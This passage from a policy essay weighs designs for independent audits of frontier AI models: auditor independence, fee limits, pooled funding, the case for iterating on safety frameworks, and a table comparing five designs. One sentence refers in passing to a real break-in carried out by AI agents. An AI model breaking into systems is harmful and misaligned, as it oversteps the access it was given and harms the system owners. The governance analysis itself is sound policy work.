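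Cooling-off periods shrink the already small pool of potential auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let recent employees of AI companies join an audit as technical subcontractors, but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid assessors to sell advice to the companies they assess. To show why such a rule matters, Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts.

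The fee limits used in financial auditing would be hard to apply to frontier AI. Auditors usually treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, so it would exceed both limits even if it served every large developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other work. A pooled fund would make the percentage much less important, because the fund, not each developer, would pay the evaluator.

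Approval by a public agency is least open to the objection that assessors depend on the companies that pay them. An agency funded by fees still depends on the industry as a whole, but no single company can replace it with a more lenient one.

### The case for early iteration

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that AI companies should develop safety practices the way they develop products, releasing an early version and improving it. Nuclear regulators can calculate the probability of a reactor accident because they know which accidents they care about. For AI, he wrote, even basic questions, such as which actors a model would help with which weapons, lacked good answers. Mature standards could take decades, and waiting for them would mean either halting AI or tolerating high risk.

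On this view, vague and poorly justified commitments are a reasonable start. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, advised critics to focus less on the lack of rigor and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they list as open. He argued that policymakers should encourage quick revision instead of writing detailed rules. A fixed ladder could keep thresholds in place that later turn out to measure the wrong thing, and companies would then work to meet them.

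The objection is strong against rules about content, such as pass marks, lists of tests or required safeguards, but much weaker against a rule about who does the checking. Anthropic dropped its fixed pass marks within about a year, partly because tests went out of date. A law could require an outside organization to review every tier without fixing where the tiers lie, so developers could keep revising them.

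Iteration also needs feedback. A company learns about a bad product from its customers, but it may not learn that it placed a model in too low a tier until someone misuses the model. An independent check provides some of this feedback earlier. Karnofsky also wrote when there were no cases of dangerous AI systems to study. Outsiders have since examined a real break-in by AI agents and found a motive that OpenAI's first account had left out.

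A narrower version of the objection does apply to independence rules. If a law required AAL-3 audits next year, companies would buy audits with that label from people who couldn't perform them. The assurance levels withstand this objection because regulators can raise the required level as methods improve. The ISO pattern and the consequence ladder withstand it if the law fixes the assessor's independence without specifying the tests. Public approval is the most vulnerable, since an agency that can block a product needs a standard clear enough to defend in court.

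Developers' freedom to revise thresholds needs one limit, because they can change a definition while their models are approaching the threshold, as Anthropic did with two thresholds this year. A ladder could allow such changes at any time but apply the old definition to models already in testing, unless the independent reviewer agreed that the new one was better.

### Combining the designs

The table gives a judgment for each design against each objection.

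| Objection | Tier ladder | Consequence ladder | ISO pattern | Assurance levels | Public approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tier set too low weakens the check | Fails | Mostly survives | Survives | Depends on who sets the level | Fails if the developer sets the tier |
| Too few assessors | Survives | Fails | Partly | Survives at AAL-1 | Fails |
| Secrecy and security | Partly | Partly | Survives with internal reviewers | Survives at the lower levels | Survives for classified evidence |
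| Speed of release | Mostly survives | Fails without phased work | Mostly survives | Survives at AAL-1 | Fails without phased work |
| Payment by the assessed company | Fails | Fails | Fails | Survives from AAL-3 | Survives |
| Early iteration | Survives | Mostly survives | Mostly survives | Survives | Fails |

The ISO pattern is the best of the five because it assigns the scarcest assessors to the cases where an error would do the most damage. It needs two changes for frontier models. Someone outside the company should review the tier, because two of the largest developers don't guarantee even a review by a separate internal department, and the payment rules should come from the pooled-fund proposals. The assurance levels can then set how deeply each assessor looks. An AAL-1 review would be feasible now for every new model, with AAL-2 for the safeguards of any model at or near the top tier.

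In the example, this means an outside team would test the model for about a month before release and check the claim that the update two months later was minor. Because the model is so close to Critical, outside auditors would also examine its safeguards, and they would have to begin during training.

Whether a public authority should also approve Critical models depends on how much one trusts a company to act on a bad report. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors' findings to count as evidence, with regulators and courts deciding what follows from them. That division fits the top tier well, because an agency with a few specialists could read the outside assessors' report and delay a release without repeating their tests. But it would need the unredacted report. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX from the beginning, but it learned too late how MCAS worked.
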